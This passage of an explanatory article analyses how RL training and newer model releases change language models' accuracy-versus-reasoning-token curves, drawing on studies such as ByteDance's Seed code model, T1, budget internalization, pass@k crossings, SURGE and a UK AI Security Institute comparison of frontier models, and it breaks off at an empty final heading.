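In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Seed, ByteDance's AI research division, reported the almost straight trajectory mentioned earlier. They started from Seed-OSS-36B-Base, an open 36-billion-parameter model, and trained it first on about 6,000 worked solutions. They then ran RL with GRPO on about 10,000 programming problems, using 16 problems per step and 32 answers to each. A program earned a reward only if it passed every test, and an answer longer than 90,000 tokens counted as wrong.

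The researchers tested successive checkpoints on AetherCode, a set of 456 problems from contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics. Accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the average number of tokens, and the same pattern held across their training setups. They describe it as "an empirical regularity of our training setup rather than a universal law".

Zhang and colleagues don't state the slope, but it can be roughly estimated. The model scored about 20 percent before RL, and their chart of the training range starts near 20,000 tokens. Without further improvements to the method, accuracy levelled off at about 33 percent, at an average of about 70,000 tokens. If the line joins those two points, its slope is about 24 points per tenfold increase in tokens.

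The narrow range of lengths is one reason to take the warning about a universal law seriously. If accuracy rises by 13 points while length triples, a logarithmic curve and a straight line with the same endpoints differ by less than 2 points at any length in between. Random variation could be about that large on 456 problems if the researchers drew one answer per problem. The data support a steady rise, but they are weaker evidence that the rise is logarithmic.

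At 33 percent accuracy, two thirds of the answers are wrong, so the average length mostly reflects wrong answers. If ByteDance's version of GRPO divides by length, as the original does, the training formula may have helped lengthen those answers too.

Zhang and colleagues use the line to compare training recipes before a run finishes. They fit it to the early checkpoints, extrapolate, and see whether a change in the recipe raises the starting point or steepens the slope. The starting point and slope describe a whole training run, so a slope of 24 doesn't mean that any one checkpoint would gain 24 points by thinking ten times as long.

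### How they steepened and raised the line

With the fixed limit, a correct answer of 89,000 tokens earns the full reward and one of 91,000 earns nothing. Randomized clipping draws a new limit between 60,000 and 90,000 tokens each time. For a correct answer of $n$ tokens within that range, the expected reward is

$$\frac{90{,}000-n}{30{,}000}.$$

A correct answer therefore earns the full reward up to 60,000 tokens, half of it on average at 75,000, and almost none at 89,000. Wrong answers earn nothing at any length, so the model can explore long solutions to hard problems without an extra penalty.

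This change should affect late checkpoints most. When answers average 20,000 tokens, few exceed 60,000, so the random limit hardly matters. As answers get longer, the limit shortens more of the correct ones, which moves the right end of the line to the left. Suppose the method cut the average answer at 33 percent accuracy from 70,000 to 55,000 tokens. The estimated slope would rise from 24 to about 30, even if no checkpoint became more accurate. Users would still get the same accuracy from fewer tokens.

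To raise the line, they first used RL to teach the model to judge whether a proposed program correctly solved a problem, typically after about 10,000 tokens of analysis. They used about 160,000 programs from earlier runs, labelled by running them against tests. At the start, the model already recognised about 96 percent of the correct programs, but only 78 percent of the programs it accepted were correct. Training raised that 78 percent to 89 percent.

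This verification warm-up also raised the model's accuracy at writing programs from about 20 to 26 percent, although the model had not yet practised that task with RL. When the researchers then trained it to write programs, it reached about 38 percent at an average of 70,000 tokens, compared with 33 percent for the run without a warm-up. At the estimated slope, a 5-point gain is equivalent to a 1.6-fold reduction in tokens.

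Both runs had about the same average length at that point, so the 5-point gain is an upward shift between two checkpoints, but only at one length. The comparison also doesn't control for training compute, because the warm-up is an extra round of RL. Some of the gain could come from the additional training, regardless of its subject.

Repeated sampling shows more clearly what each stage added. Zhang and colleagues drew up to 256 answers per problem from three fixed checkpoints and plotted pass@k against the total number of tokens. The checkpoints before and after the warm-up started 6 points apart, but with 256 attempts both solved 57 to 59 percent of problems. The warm-up mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. The checkpoint with full training reached 73 percent and was ahead at every token count, so the earlier ones could not catch up within that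 range by using more tokens for extra attempts. This compares fixed models, but it doesn't show what they would gain from longer chains of thought.

### The plateau at 90,000 tokens

The run without a warm-up stopped improving when its average answer length reached about 70,000 tokens. By then, many answers were probably close to the 90,000-token limit, and any that exceeded it scored zero. The plateau may therefore be due more to the limit than to the model.

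| Training recipe | Length limit | Average length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warm-up | 90,000 | About 70,000 | Levels off at about 33% |
| Verification warm-up | 90,000 | About 70,000 | About 38% |
| Verification warm-up, continued | 120,000 | Over 100,000 by the end | Still rising |

Raising the limit to 120,000 tokens let the warmed-up run keep improving along roughly the same line. This supports the idea that the limit caused the plateau, but Zhang and colleagues report the extension only for that run. The run without the warm-up might have stayed at 33 percent even with a higher limit.

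Continuing to raise the limit soon takes a lot of compute. In a standard transformer, each new token attends to all earlier ones, so the computation for attention grows with the square of the length. At an average length of about 100,000 tokens, a single ByteDance training step took around 4 hours on 256 A100 processors, or about 1,000 processor-hours. About a hundred such steps would take as many processor-hours as DeepSeek used for the whole of R1-Zero (about 101,000), though DeepSeek used the newer H800.

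### A training trajectory and a model's curve on one graph

To avoid this problem, Zhang and colleagues extended the reasoning at test time instead. The model writes a program, checks it, and revises it if it fails, for up to 16 rounds. They can also run up to 16 of these threads in parallel and pick the program that passes the most checks. They plot the results on the same token axis as the training run.

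| What changes | Average tokens | Accuracy | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, through training | 20,000 to 70,000 | About 20 to 33% | About 24 |
| Rounds of checking and revision | 60,000 to 160,000 | 34 to 49% | 35 |
| More rounds | 160,000 to 500,000 | 49 to 55% | 12 |
| Number of parallel threads | 500,000 to 7.6 million | 55 to 61% | 5 |

The first row is a training trajectory. The other three come from a single trained model, so they form an accuracy-versus-token curve for this testing procedure. That curve starts steeper than the trajectory and then becomes much flatter. Extending the training line to 7.6 million tokens would predict over 80 percent accuracy, about 20 points more than the model achieved.

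The study also compares the model in the table, which practised the whole cycle of writing, checking and revising during RL, with a model that learned to write and check in separate stages. The separately trained model scored about 4 points higher with a single answer of around 65,000 tokens, but the model in the table caught up at about 2 million tokens and finished slightly ahead, at 61 percent to 60. Because the curves cross, testing only single answers would have favoured the model that did slightly worse at the largest token budgets.

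### When length and accuracy don't rise together

Other training runs show that higher accuracy doesn't have to come with longer answers. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports on three base models trained with several methods of controlling length and tested on mathematics and programming. Accuracy was highest at an intermediate average length, and models that wrote more did the same or worse.

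That seems to conflict with the strong positive correlations between runs reported in *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Both results could be right if all the runs in that paper ended below the best length.

*e1* (2025) trained a model to follow an effort level in the prompt and recorded accuracy and tokens at each stage. Answers got shorter throughout training on all three mathematics benchmarks, and they shortened faster on the relatively easy MATH-500 than on AIME. At effort levels of 70 percent or more, accuracy still rose.

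On a graph of accuracy against tokens, those checkpoints move up and to the left. That movement alone shows that the curve has shifted upward, provided that extra tokens don't make the late checkpoint worse. If it beats the early one with fewer tokens, it should also beat it with the same number. The same reasoning doesn't work for R1-Zero or the ByteDance model, because their late checkpoints used more tokens to get their higher scores.

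## What happens to the curve when every checkpoint is tested at many lengths?

The DeepSeek and ByteDance plots include only one length per checkpoint, so they don't show how an early checkpoint would do with a late one's token budget. Hou and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, measured this for T1, a model they trained from Qwen2.5-32B. They tested the model before RL and at several points during it, under the same set of thinking limits. Later checkpoints were more accurate at every limit, and their accuracy rose more as the limit increased. Other experiments have since found instead that RL raises accuracy at small budgets and lowers it at large ones.

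### T1's curves

Before RL, Hou and colleagues fine-tuned the model on worked solutions to about 12,000 problems. The solutions included mistakes and their corrections, so the model had learned to imitate long reasoning by the time RL began. For RL they chose about 30,000 hard problems, keeping only those with at least one right answer in 16 attempts but a success rate below 30 percent.

The supervised model and the checkpoint 30 percent of the way through RL gained very little from a higher token limit. The checkpoint at 60 percent gained substantially, and the final one improved on all three mathematics benchmarks, including Omni-MATH-500, a sample of 500 olympiad-level problems.

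| Benchmark | Supervised model's reported score | Final model, smallest limit | Final model, largest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 24.9% | 30% | 50% |
| Omni-MATH-500 | 34.6% | 38% | 49% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 86% | 92% |

Hou and colleagues conclude that harder tasks benefit more from longer thinking. That is true in percentage points, but accuracy on MATH-500 could rise by only 14 points. Longer thinking removed 43 percent of the wrong answers on MATH-500, compared with 29 percent on AIME and 18 percent on Omni-MATH-500.

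The paper also reports single reasoning steps that changed the model's answer from wrong to right, 108 on AIME and 126 on Omni-MATH-500. These steps often contained words such as "wait" and "perhaps". The paper doesn't count the steps that changed a right answer to a wrong one, so readers have to judge the net benefit from the curves.

### Splitting T1's gain on AIME

T1 provides the kind of score that was missing for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the old model's accuracy at the new model's length. Hou and colleagues call the supervised model's gains from higher limits "minimal". If that model's accuracy stays flat at about 25 percent, the four scores are as follows.

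| | Smallest limit | Largest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 25% | 25% |
| Final model | 30% | 50% |

How the 25-point gain divides between the upward shift and longer thinking depends on which change comes first. Changing the model first attributes 5 points to the shift and 20 to longer thinking, while changing the token limit first attributes all 25 to the shift. The interaction term is 20 points, so most of the gain needed both the training and the higher limit. A leftward factor can't be calculated because the supervised model stays below 30 percent at every limit tested.

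The result doesn't depend on the supervised curve being perfectly flat. If it rose by 5 points and ended at 25 percent, the shift would be 10 points at the smallest limit and 25 at the largest, and the interaction would still be 15.

The result depends more on how short the smallest limit is. In their other test, Hou and colleagues cut each response at a fraction of its own length, and the final model's accuracy on AIME started at 24 percent instead of 30. At that starting point, training adds no accuracy. But when responses are cut very early, the score mostly reflects the base model that writes the answers, which hides whatever training added.

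Cutting off the reasoning also penalises the final model more than the supervised one if the final model has learned to reason at greater length. Asking for a brief answer instead might raise its score at the smallest limit from 30 to 40 percent. That would halve the 20-point interaction, so 20 points is closer to an upper estimate.

The curve may also be flat because Hou and colleagues plot accuracy against the maximum length, not the length the model used. If the supervised model usually stops after 3,000 tokens, raising its limit from 4,000 to 16,000 changes almost nothing, even if more reasoning would help. In a companion run on a 14-billion-parameter model, RL lengthened the responses. Some of the interaction may therefore come from the RL-trained model using more of the allowed length than the supervised model does.

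The curves come from one training run of one fairly small model. Hou and colleagues ran AIME 32 times, which removes most of the random variation between answers, but the test still has only 30 questions. Training and testing both used a limit of 16,384 tokens, so the curves don't show how the model performs when it thinks for longer than it could in training.

### When RL lowers accuracy at long lengths

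Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, tested models well beyond the token limit used in training. They trained three small models that already produced long reasoning, using RL with a low limit. A response that reached the limit without a final answer earned no reward. The table shows one run, in which they trained Qwen3.5-4B with a limit of 8,000 tokens and tested it on 60 AIME problems, with 16 answers to each.

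| Limit during testing | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

RL raised accuracy by 41 points at the training limit and lowered it by 22 points at 64,000 tokens. Most of these scores have a margin of error of about 10 points, much smaller than the reversal. The reversal also appeared in all 18 mathematics runs, which covered the three models, two training limits for each and three random seeds.

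With 64,000 tokens available, the starting model used 27,300 on average. The models trained with an 8,000-token limit used 6,200, so their curve on a graph of accuracy against average tokens would end at 6,200 tokens. Zavidnyi and colleagues call this budget internalization, because the training limit has become part of the model's behaviour.

Removing a trained model's answer and appending "Wait" up to four times made it think for about 2,600 more tokens but didn't improve its AIME accuracy at the 64,000-token limit. This suggests that stopping early isn't the whole problem. However, 2,600 tokens is only a small part of the roughly 21,000 missing, so the experiment can't show what the model would do with the rest.

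Part of the gain at low token limits comes from finishing on time. At 8,000 tokens, 95 percent of the starting model's AIME answers hit the limit. When the researchers forced it to answer at 4,000 tokens, its accuracy rose by 9 points, about a quarter of the average lead of the models trained at that limit. On GPQA Diamond, doing the same added 56 points, because the starting model had often reasoned enough to answer a science question by then but kept reasoning.

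The accuracy loss at high test limits seems to depend on how many responses the token limit cuts off during training. When RL used the same 8,000-token limit but much easier school problems from the GSM8K dataset, accuracy rose 12 points at a test limit of 8,000 tokens and fell only 7 at 64,000. Forcing an answer whenever a training response hit the limit removed most of the loss, but also most of the gain.

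The effect doesn't require RL. Zavidnyi and colleagues found it again when they trained a model to imitate solutions they had cut short, but not when they trained it on solutions that were short to begin with. A model can apparently learn to be brief without losing the ability to benefit from long thinking.

Losing that ability matters less on some tasks. On LiveCodeBench, with 64,000 tokens allowed, the model trained at 8,000 tokens scored 1 point lower than its starting model but used 8,300 tokens instead of 38,300, which a user would probably prefer.

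### Why crossing curves have no single shift

The two Qwen curves cross at roughly 26,000 tokens. To reach 50 percent accuracy, the trained model needs just over a third as many tokens as the starting model. The trained model never reaches 60 percent, so the token counts can't be compared at that level.

Accuracy rises by 47.3 points from the starting model at 8,000 tokens to the trained model at 64,000, but there is no single way to divide that gain between training and token count.

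| Order of the changes | Contribution of training | Contribution of the higher limit |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | +41.2 | +6.1 |
| Limit first | −22.3 | +69.6 |
| Average of the two | +9.4 | +37.9 |

Training raises accuracy by about 9 points on average across lengths, but it raises accuracy a lot at 8,000 tokens and lowers it a lot at 64,000. A fair summary gives the length at which the curves cross and the size of the lead on each side.

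T1's curves might also cross if someone tested them beyond 16,384 tokens. But T1 started from a model whose accuracy barely rose with the token limit, so it had little long-reasoning ability for RL to damage. Qwen3.5-4B already reached 79 percent accuracy with a 64,000-token limit before RL. The result of RL therefore depends on both the starting model's curve and the training limit.

*BudgetThinker* (2025) describes a model trained to follow a token budget set by the user. After RL, the model beat the version with only supervised training at every budget tested. The RL rewarded the model for working within a stated budget, which may help it keep the ability to answer at several lengths. The comparison doesn't test that explanation directly because it has no matching run with a single fixed limit.

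### Many answers instead of one long answer

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports another crossing, which appears when each model gets more attempts instead of more tokens to think with. The study compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using pass@$k$, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is right. The RL models led at one answer, but the starting models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL version by about 9 points at 128 answers.

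If a model has a chance $p$ of solving a question in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ independent attempts, called pass@k, is $1-(1-p)^k$. Training can raise the average $p$ across questions while reducing $p$ to zero on some of them.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | pass@1 | pass@7 | pass@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10% | 10% | 10% | 52% | 99% |
| After RL | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% | 50% |

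Yue and colleagues found this pattern. After RL, the number of Minerva questions that a 7-billion-parameter model nearly always solved went up, but so did the number it never solved. Across successive checkpoints of one run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while pass@256 gradually fell.

One possible explanation for the loss is that RL only made the answers too similar to one another. Raising the randomness of the RL model's output to match the starting model's improved its pass@k slightly, but it still scored below the starting model. Less varied output therefore explains only part of the loss.

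Lucky guesses are a bigger concern in mathematics than in programming, where a guessed program rarely passes every test. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues read the working behind the rare successes on the hardest questions. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such questions, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6, and the RL model for 4 of 6. The base models could evidently solve most of these questions, but the AIME sample is too small to show which model can solve more.

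The horizontal axis of these graphs shows the number of answers, not tokens. If RL doubled the length of each answer, the RL model could produce only half as many answers with the same number of tokens, and the starting model would catch up after even fewer of its own answers. A user who takes the first answer is still better off with the RL model.

### Does longer RL remove the crossing?

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL makes models find solutions more reliably but doesn't teach them fundamentally new reasoning. In contrast, training a model to imitate the stronger DeepSeek-R1 raised its pass@k curve above the base model's throughout. They leave open whether much more RL would do the same. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) summarise the later research as showing that early RL mainly makes sampling more efficient, while actually expanding a model's reasoning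 takes prolonged training.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives evidence for both parts of that summary. It examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small model failed before RL and solved afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In another run, training for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30 to 41 percent, even when the marking ignored the answer's format. This gain was measured with one answer per question, so it doesn't show whether the extra training also helped on problems the original model could never solve.

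*Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports large improvements from prolonged training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, including 14.7 percent in mathematics and 54.8 percent on logic puzzles. Curves can still cross despite average gains like these, as they did for Yue's RL models.

*Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) plots pass@k for up to 16 answers. Over that range, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters kept a clear lead over their starting versions, while the lead of a 1.5-billion-parameter model narrowed. The paper takes the larger models' leads as a sign of new reasoning ability. But the curves in Yue's tests often crossed only after tens or hundreds of answers, so a test that stops at 16 could easily miss a crossing.

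### What one point up and to the left proves

These comparisons all treat the saved checkpoints as the only models a training run can produce. In *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a new model from two checkpoints of the same run, without further RL. On AIME 2024, the new model scored higher than either checkpoint and used fewer tokens than the more accurate one.

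They call the method SURGE. It starts from an accurate checkpoint, the anchor, and one that gives shorter answers, the donor. Let $W_0$ be a matrix of weights before RL, and let $\Delta_a$ and $\Delta_b$ be the changes RL had made to it by the time of the anchor and the donor. The new matrix is

$$W_S = W_0 + K(\Delta_a) + \big[\Delta_b - K(\Delta_b)\big].$$

The operation $K$ keeps the part of a change that lies along the main directions of the anchor's change. SURGE finds these directions with singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a matrix into components ordered by size. The new model takes the main part of the change from the anchor and the remainder from the donor. Combining two 1.5-billion-parameter checkpoints took less than a minute on one graphics processor.

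| AIME 2024 | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Donor | 47.50% | 7,651 |
| Anchor | 50.83% | 8,065 |
| SURGE | 54.17% | 7,798 |

The anchor's score was also the highest of 19 checkpoints measured. As with e1, the SURGE model reaches higher accuracy with fewer tokens, so its curve is above the anchor's as long as extra tokens don't lower its accuracy. In that case, RL compute alone wouldn't determine the curve, since better use of the same training run can raise it.

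The AIME scores alone are too noisy to establish this. Each model answered 30 questions four times, and SURGE got 65 answers right while the anchor got 61. Across the four rounds, the two models' scores had standard deviations of 6.4 and 7.95 points, so the 3.3-point difference between them has a standard error of about 5. Yang and colleagues don't claim that the difference is statistically significant.

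Yang and colleagues' wider results are more persuasive. SURGE was more accurate than the anchor on all nine mathematics benchmarks for this model and on eight of nine for another, and used fewer tokens every time. However, they chose how much of the anchor's change to keep after an initial study of mathematics, so some of that advantage may come from choosing a setting that happened to score well.

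They then applied the same rule to a 7-billion-parameter programming model. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming tasks, SURGE scored 83.7 percent, compared with 82.0 for the anchor and 82.8 for the donor, the best saved checkpoint. But SURGE used 13 percent more tokens than the donor. On a curve with a slope of about 16 points, that many extra tokens would produce the same 0.9-point gain, so this result doesn't show an upward shift over the best checkpoint.

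The 19 checkpoints of that programming run show a much clearer gain. During the first 100 steps, accuracy rose from 42.1 to 65.1 percent while the average length more than doubled, so the cause of that gain is uncertain. Between steps 100 and 1,500, accuracy rose by another 18 points while the average length fell from 5,090 to 4,173 tokens, so longer thinking can't explain the later gain.

Even a well-measured result showing higher accuracy with fewer tokens describes only one part of the curve. Yang and colleagues write that SURGE raises the "accuracy ceiling", by which they mean the best score measured with a 32,000-token limit. They didn't test several limits, so the curve's slope and the accuracy the model would approach with unlimited tokens are unknown.

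The Qwen3.5-4B experiment shows how misleading such a point can be. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, the trained model was far more accurate than its starting model and gave shorter answers. At 64,000 tokens, it got 44 percent of the questions wrong, while the starting model got only 21 percent wrong. A tester who tried only the 8,000-token limit would have recommended the trained model for every budget.

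## Do newer models move the whole curve or extend it?

The comparisons at many lengths described so far used checkpoints of fairly small models. Outsiders can't get checkpoints of the largest commercial models, but they can draw a curve for each release. McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Newer models usually started solving tasks with fewer tokens, which moves the curve left. They also extended the curve by solving tasks that older models failed at every budget tested, and this change was more consistent than the shift left.

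### The models, the tasks and the budgets

In the main part of their study, McFadyen and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam, HealthBench, SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench (tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands). They used only 12 tasks from FrontierMath and 86 to 100 from each of the other benchmarks. Each model attempted every task five times with correctness feedback and five times without.

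They also used AISI's existing results from two cybersecurity tests, which include only attempts with feedback. Ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent proves it has exploited a weakness by finding a hidden piece of text. Five attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The token caps were 50 million for the first test and 100 million for the second. The newest model in both tests was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

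These budgets are far larger than the models' context windows, which were as small as 200,000 tokens for some of them. On the main benchmarks, when an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with the model's own summary. Each call to the model could include at most 16,000 tokens of reasoning. A larger budget therefore allowed more rounds of work, such as running a program or submitting a new answer, rather than a longer unbroken chain of thought. This means the slopes in this study aren't comparable with those on AIME in OpenAI's charts.

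Successive releases differ in size, pre-training and tools as well as in RL, so the shifts between their curves don't measure RL alone. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) shows how much size can matter by comparing gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model, which had nine times as much training compute, scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, it also gained about five times as much accuracy per extra token. The smaller model gained more per extra token on tau2-bench, which tests agents in customer-service conversations.

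### How much the usual budgets miss

For each benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues compared accuracy at their cap with accuracy at the budget that published evaluations usually allow. The last column of the table shows the average gain in accuracy per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Cap in the study | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 points |
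| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6.3 points |
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | About 9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | About 1 point |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

The two software benchmarks are similar in the fourth column but differ in the fifth. Scores on TerminalBench rose little because its usual budget was already close to the cap, and its curve was still rising almost as steeply as FrontierMath's. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro barely rose even though the budget nearly doubled.

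The measured gain from a larger token budget depends on the starting budget as much as on the cap. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 post on the same research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 percent. Most of that gain occurs below the upper end of the usual budgets, so an evaluator who allows 7 or 16 million tokens already sees it.

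Gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam also vary widely between models. The spread around each average gain is more than 10 points either way, nearly as large as the gain itself. On FrontierMath, a single problem is worth 8 points.

### When is a curve flat?

To decide whether a model had stopped improving, McFadyen and colleagues measured the slope over the last doubling of the budget:

$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap})-y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10}2}.$$

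Here $y(t)$ is cumulative accuracy at $t$ tokens. They call growth weak if $g_{\text{cap}}$ is below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, meaning the last doubling of the token count added less than 0.3 points.

By this test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million. On HealthBench, every model's curve had flattened within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the curves for the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, flattened early, while the later models generally kept improving. This is the study's clearest sign that newer models extend the curve.

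A plateau doesn't show whether a model is weak or strong. On The Last Ones, the curves for the oldest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview, both flattened. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have got stuck early in the attack, while Mythos Preview had completed most of it.

A few attempts can also change the test's result. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, one success in the second half of the token budget adds 0.2 points and the curve counts as flat, but two add 0.4 and it counts as rising. On FrontierMath, one such success out of 60 attempts adds 1.7 points, so a model's curve can count as flat only if no attempt succeeds in the second half. In its earlier work on cyber tasks, AISI found that each doubling of tokens added about the same number of points, but warned that larger samples could move the curves and the plateaus.

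Many curves flatten because the attempts have ended. To save tokens, McFadyen and colleagues stopped an attempt when another model judged that three or more submissions in a row gave the same answer. Without feedback, this rule ended 98 percent of attempts on Humanity's Last Exam and 94 percent on FrontierMath. A plateau on those benchmarks mostly shows where the models ran out of new answers, and it can't show what they would have done if better prompted to keep searching. On TerminalBench, by contrast, about a third of attempts without feedback used the whole budget.

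Telling the model whether each answer is right can prompt it to continue. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting more than once added 25 points with this feedback and 9 points without it. Feedback also changed the shape of some curves. Opus 4's curve flattened before 5 million tokens without feedback, but was still rising at the cap with it.

The curve with feedback is realistic for programming, where tests can confirm that a solution works, but much less so for expert questions that nobody has answered yet. Feedback helped less on SWE-Bench Pro and made no statistically clear difference to eventual success on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and HealthBench.

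### Reach, efficiency and reliability

McFadyen and colleagues then examined individual tasks to find out how newer models improved. They count a task as unlocked if the model solves it in at least two attempts. Reach is the share of tasks unlocked. Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve an unlocked task, and reliability is the share of attempts at unlocked tasks that succeed.

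For each benchmark, they estimated how the three quantities change with a model's release date and a task's difficulty. They put the oldest and newest models one unit apart on the date scale, so each date coefficient is the estimated change between those two models on a task of average difficulty. For efficiency, the outcome is the base-10 logarithm of the token count, so the coefficient of −0.599 for the capture-the-flag tasks means about 4.0 ($10^{0.599}$) times fewer tokens.

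| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Reduction in tokens per solved task | Reduction on tasks every model unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | +49 points | +22 points | 4.0 times | 2.5 times |
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | 1.5 times (not significant) | Too few tasks |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | 1.5 times | 1.6 times |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | None | 1.1 times (not significant) |
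| HealthBench | +10 points | +1 point (not significant) | 2.0 times | 1.6 times |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks, and reliability improved on all but HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four of the six, mostly by a factor of 2 or less in about ten months. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag tasks, the gains in reach came mostly on the harder tasks.

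The FrontierMath estimates are the largest in the table and the least certain. They rest on only 12 problems, so a 63-point gain in reach corresponds to seven or eight problems. The newer models may also have seen some of these public problems in training, which would inflate their apparent progress.

Newer models solve harder tasks, which tend to take more tokens, so average tokens per solved task can rise even if a model needs fewer tokens on every task its predecessor could solve. To account for this selection effect, McFadyen and colleagues repeated the calculation with only the tasks that every model could solve (last column). The results were similar, so selection doesn't explain why the efficiency gains are small. FrontierMath had only four such problems, too few for a separate estimate.

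### How the three measures relate to the curve

Reach and reliability almost completely determine a curve's height at the cap. If a model unlocks 60 percent of tasks and succeeds in 80 percent of its attempts at them, its accuracy is 48 percent, plus a little for tasks it solved only once. Tokens per solved task don't enter this calculation. A gain at the cap will therefore show up as reach or reliability, so the finding that these two drive progress at large budgets follows partly from the definitions. The size of the efficiency gains is more informative.

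McFadyen and colleagues measured reach at a finite token cap, so an increase in reach does not necessarily mean a higher ceiling. Suppose the old model needs 15 million tokens for a task and the new one needs 8 million. With a cap of 10 million, the task counts as newly unlocked, although the curve has only shifted left by a factor of about 2.

Higher reliability can also increase the number of tasks a model appears able to solve. Suppose a task counts as solved when a model succeeds at least twice in ten attempts. A model that succeeds 20 percent of the time has a 62 percent chance of meeting that threshold. If its success rate rises to 40 percent, that chance is 95 percent. Some of the tasks that only a newer model seems able to solve may be ones the older model could already solve occasionally.

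Greater reliability comes closest to an upward shift, because more attempts at the same tasks succeed. But an upward shift means higher accuracy at the same number of tokens, while the study counts success at any point before the cap. An older model may succeed less often because it makes mistakes or because it runs out of tokens, and these two causes would look different on the curve.

Efficiency corresponds to a leftward shift, but only for the tasks a model solves. It leaves out all the tokens spent on failures.

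### From 43 million tokens to 5 million

In Epoch AI's comparison on FrontierMath, o4-mini needed 8.6 times as many tokens as GPT-5.2, released eight months later, to reach about 27 percent accuracy. That seems hard to reconcile with McFadyen and colleagues' estimate that, on the same benchmark, GPT-5 and Opus 4 used only 1.5 times as many tokens per solved task as the newest models. They can't rule out that there was no reduction.

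Both results can be right, because a curve can move far to the left without any solved task taking fewer tokens. For example, on an invented benchmark, an old model might solve 10 percent of tasks with between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, another 10 percent with up to 1 million, and a final 10 percent with up to 10 million. The new model solves twice as many tasks in each range.

| | 100,000 tokens | 1 million | 10 million | Typical tokens per solved task |
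|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 20% | 30% | About 320,000 |
| New model | 20% | 40% | 60% | About 320,000 |

The new model reaches 20 percent accuracy with a tenth of the tokens the older model needed, but it still needs as many tokens for a typical solved task. The curve shifts left entirely because the new model can solve more tasks.

Tokens spent on failed problems can produce the same effect. Suppose two models both solve 27 of 100 problems and use 50,000 tokens on each one they solve. The old model spends 500,000 tokens on every problem it fails, while the new one stops after 50,000. The old model uses about 38 million tokens in total and the new one uses 5 million. That is a saving of about seven eighths, but McFadyen and colleagues' measure would show no gain in efficiency.

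The effort settings widen the gap further, because Epoch AI's figure for o4-mini comes from high effort and the one for GPT-5.2 from low effort. O4-mini was probably on the flat upper part of its curve, where each extra point of accuracy takes many tokens, while GPT-5.2 was probably near the start of its curve. McFadyen and colleagues ran all their models at high effort, so they didn't measure how few tokens GPT-5.2 could use at lower settings.

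Cost fell less than token use. Epoch AI estimates that cost fell roughly threefold, which implies that GPT-5.2's tokens cost about three times as much as o4-mini's. Some of the token savings may come from using a larger model that does more with each token. But developers have also trained models to reason more concisely. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic substantially shortened Claude's reasoning between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Overall, Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year.

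### Did the curves become steeper?

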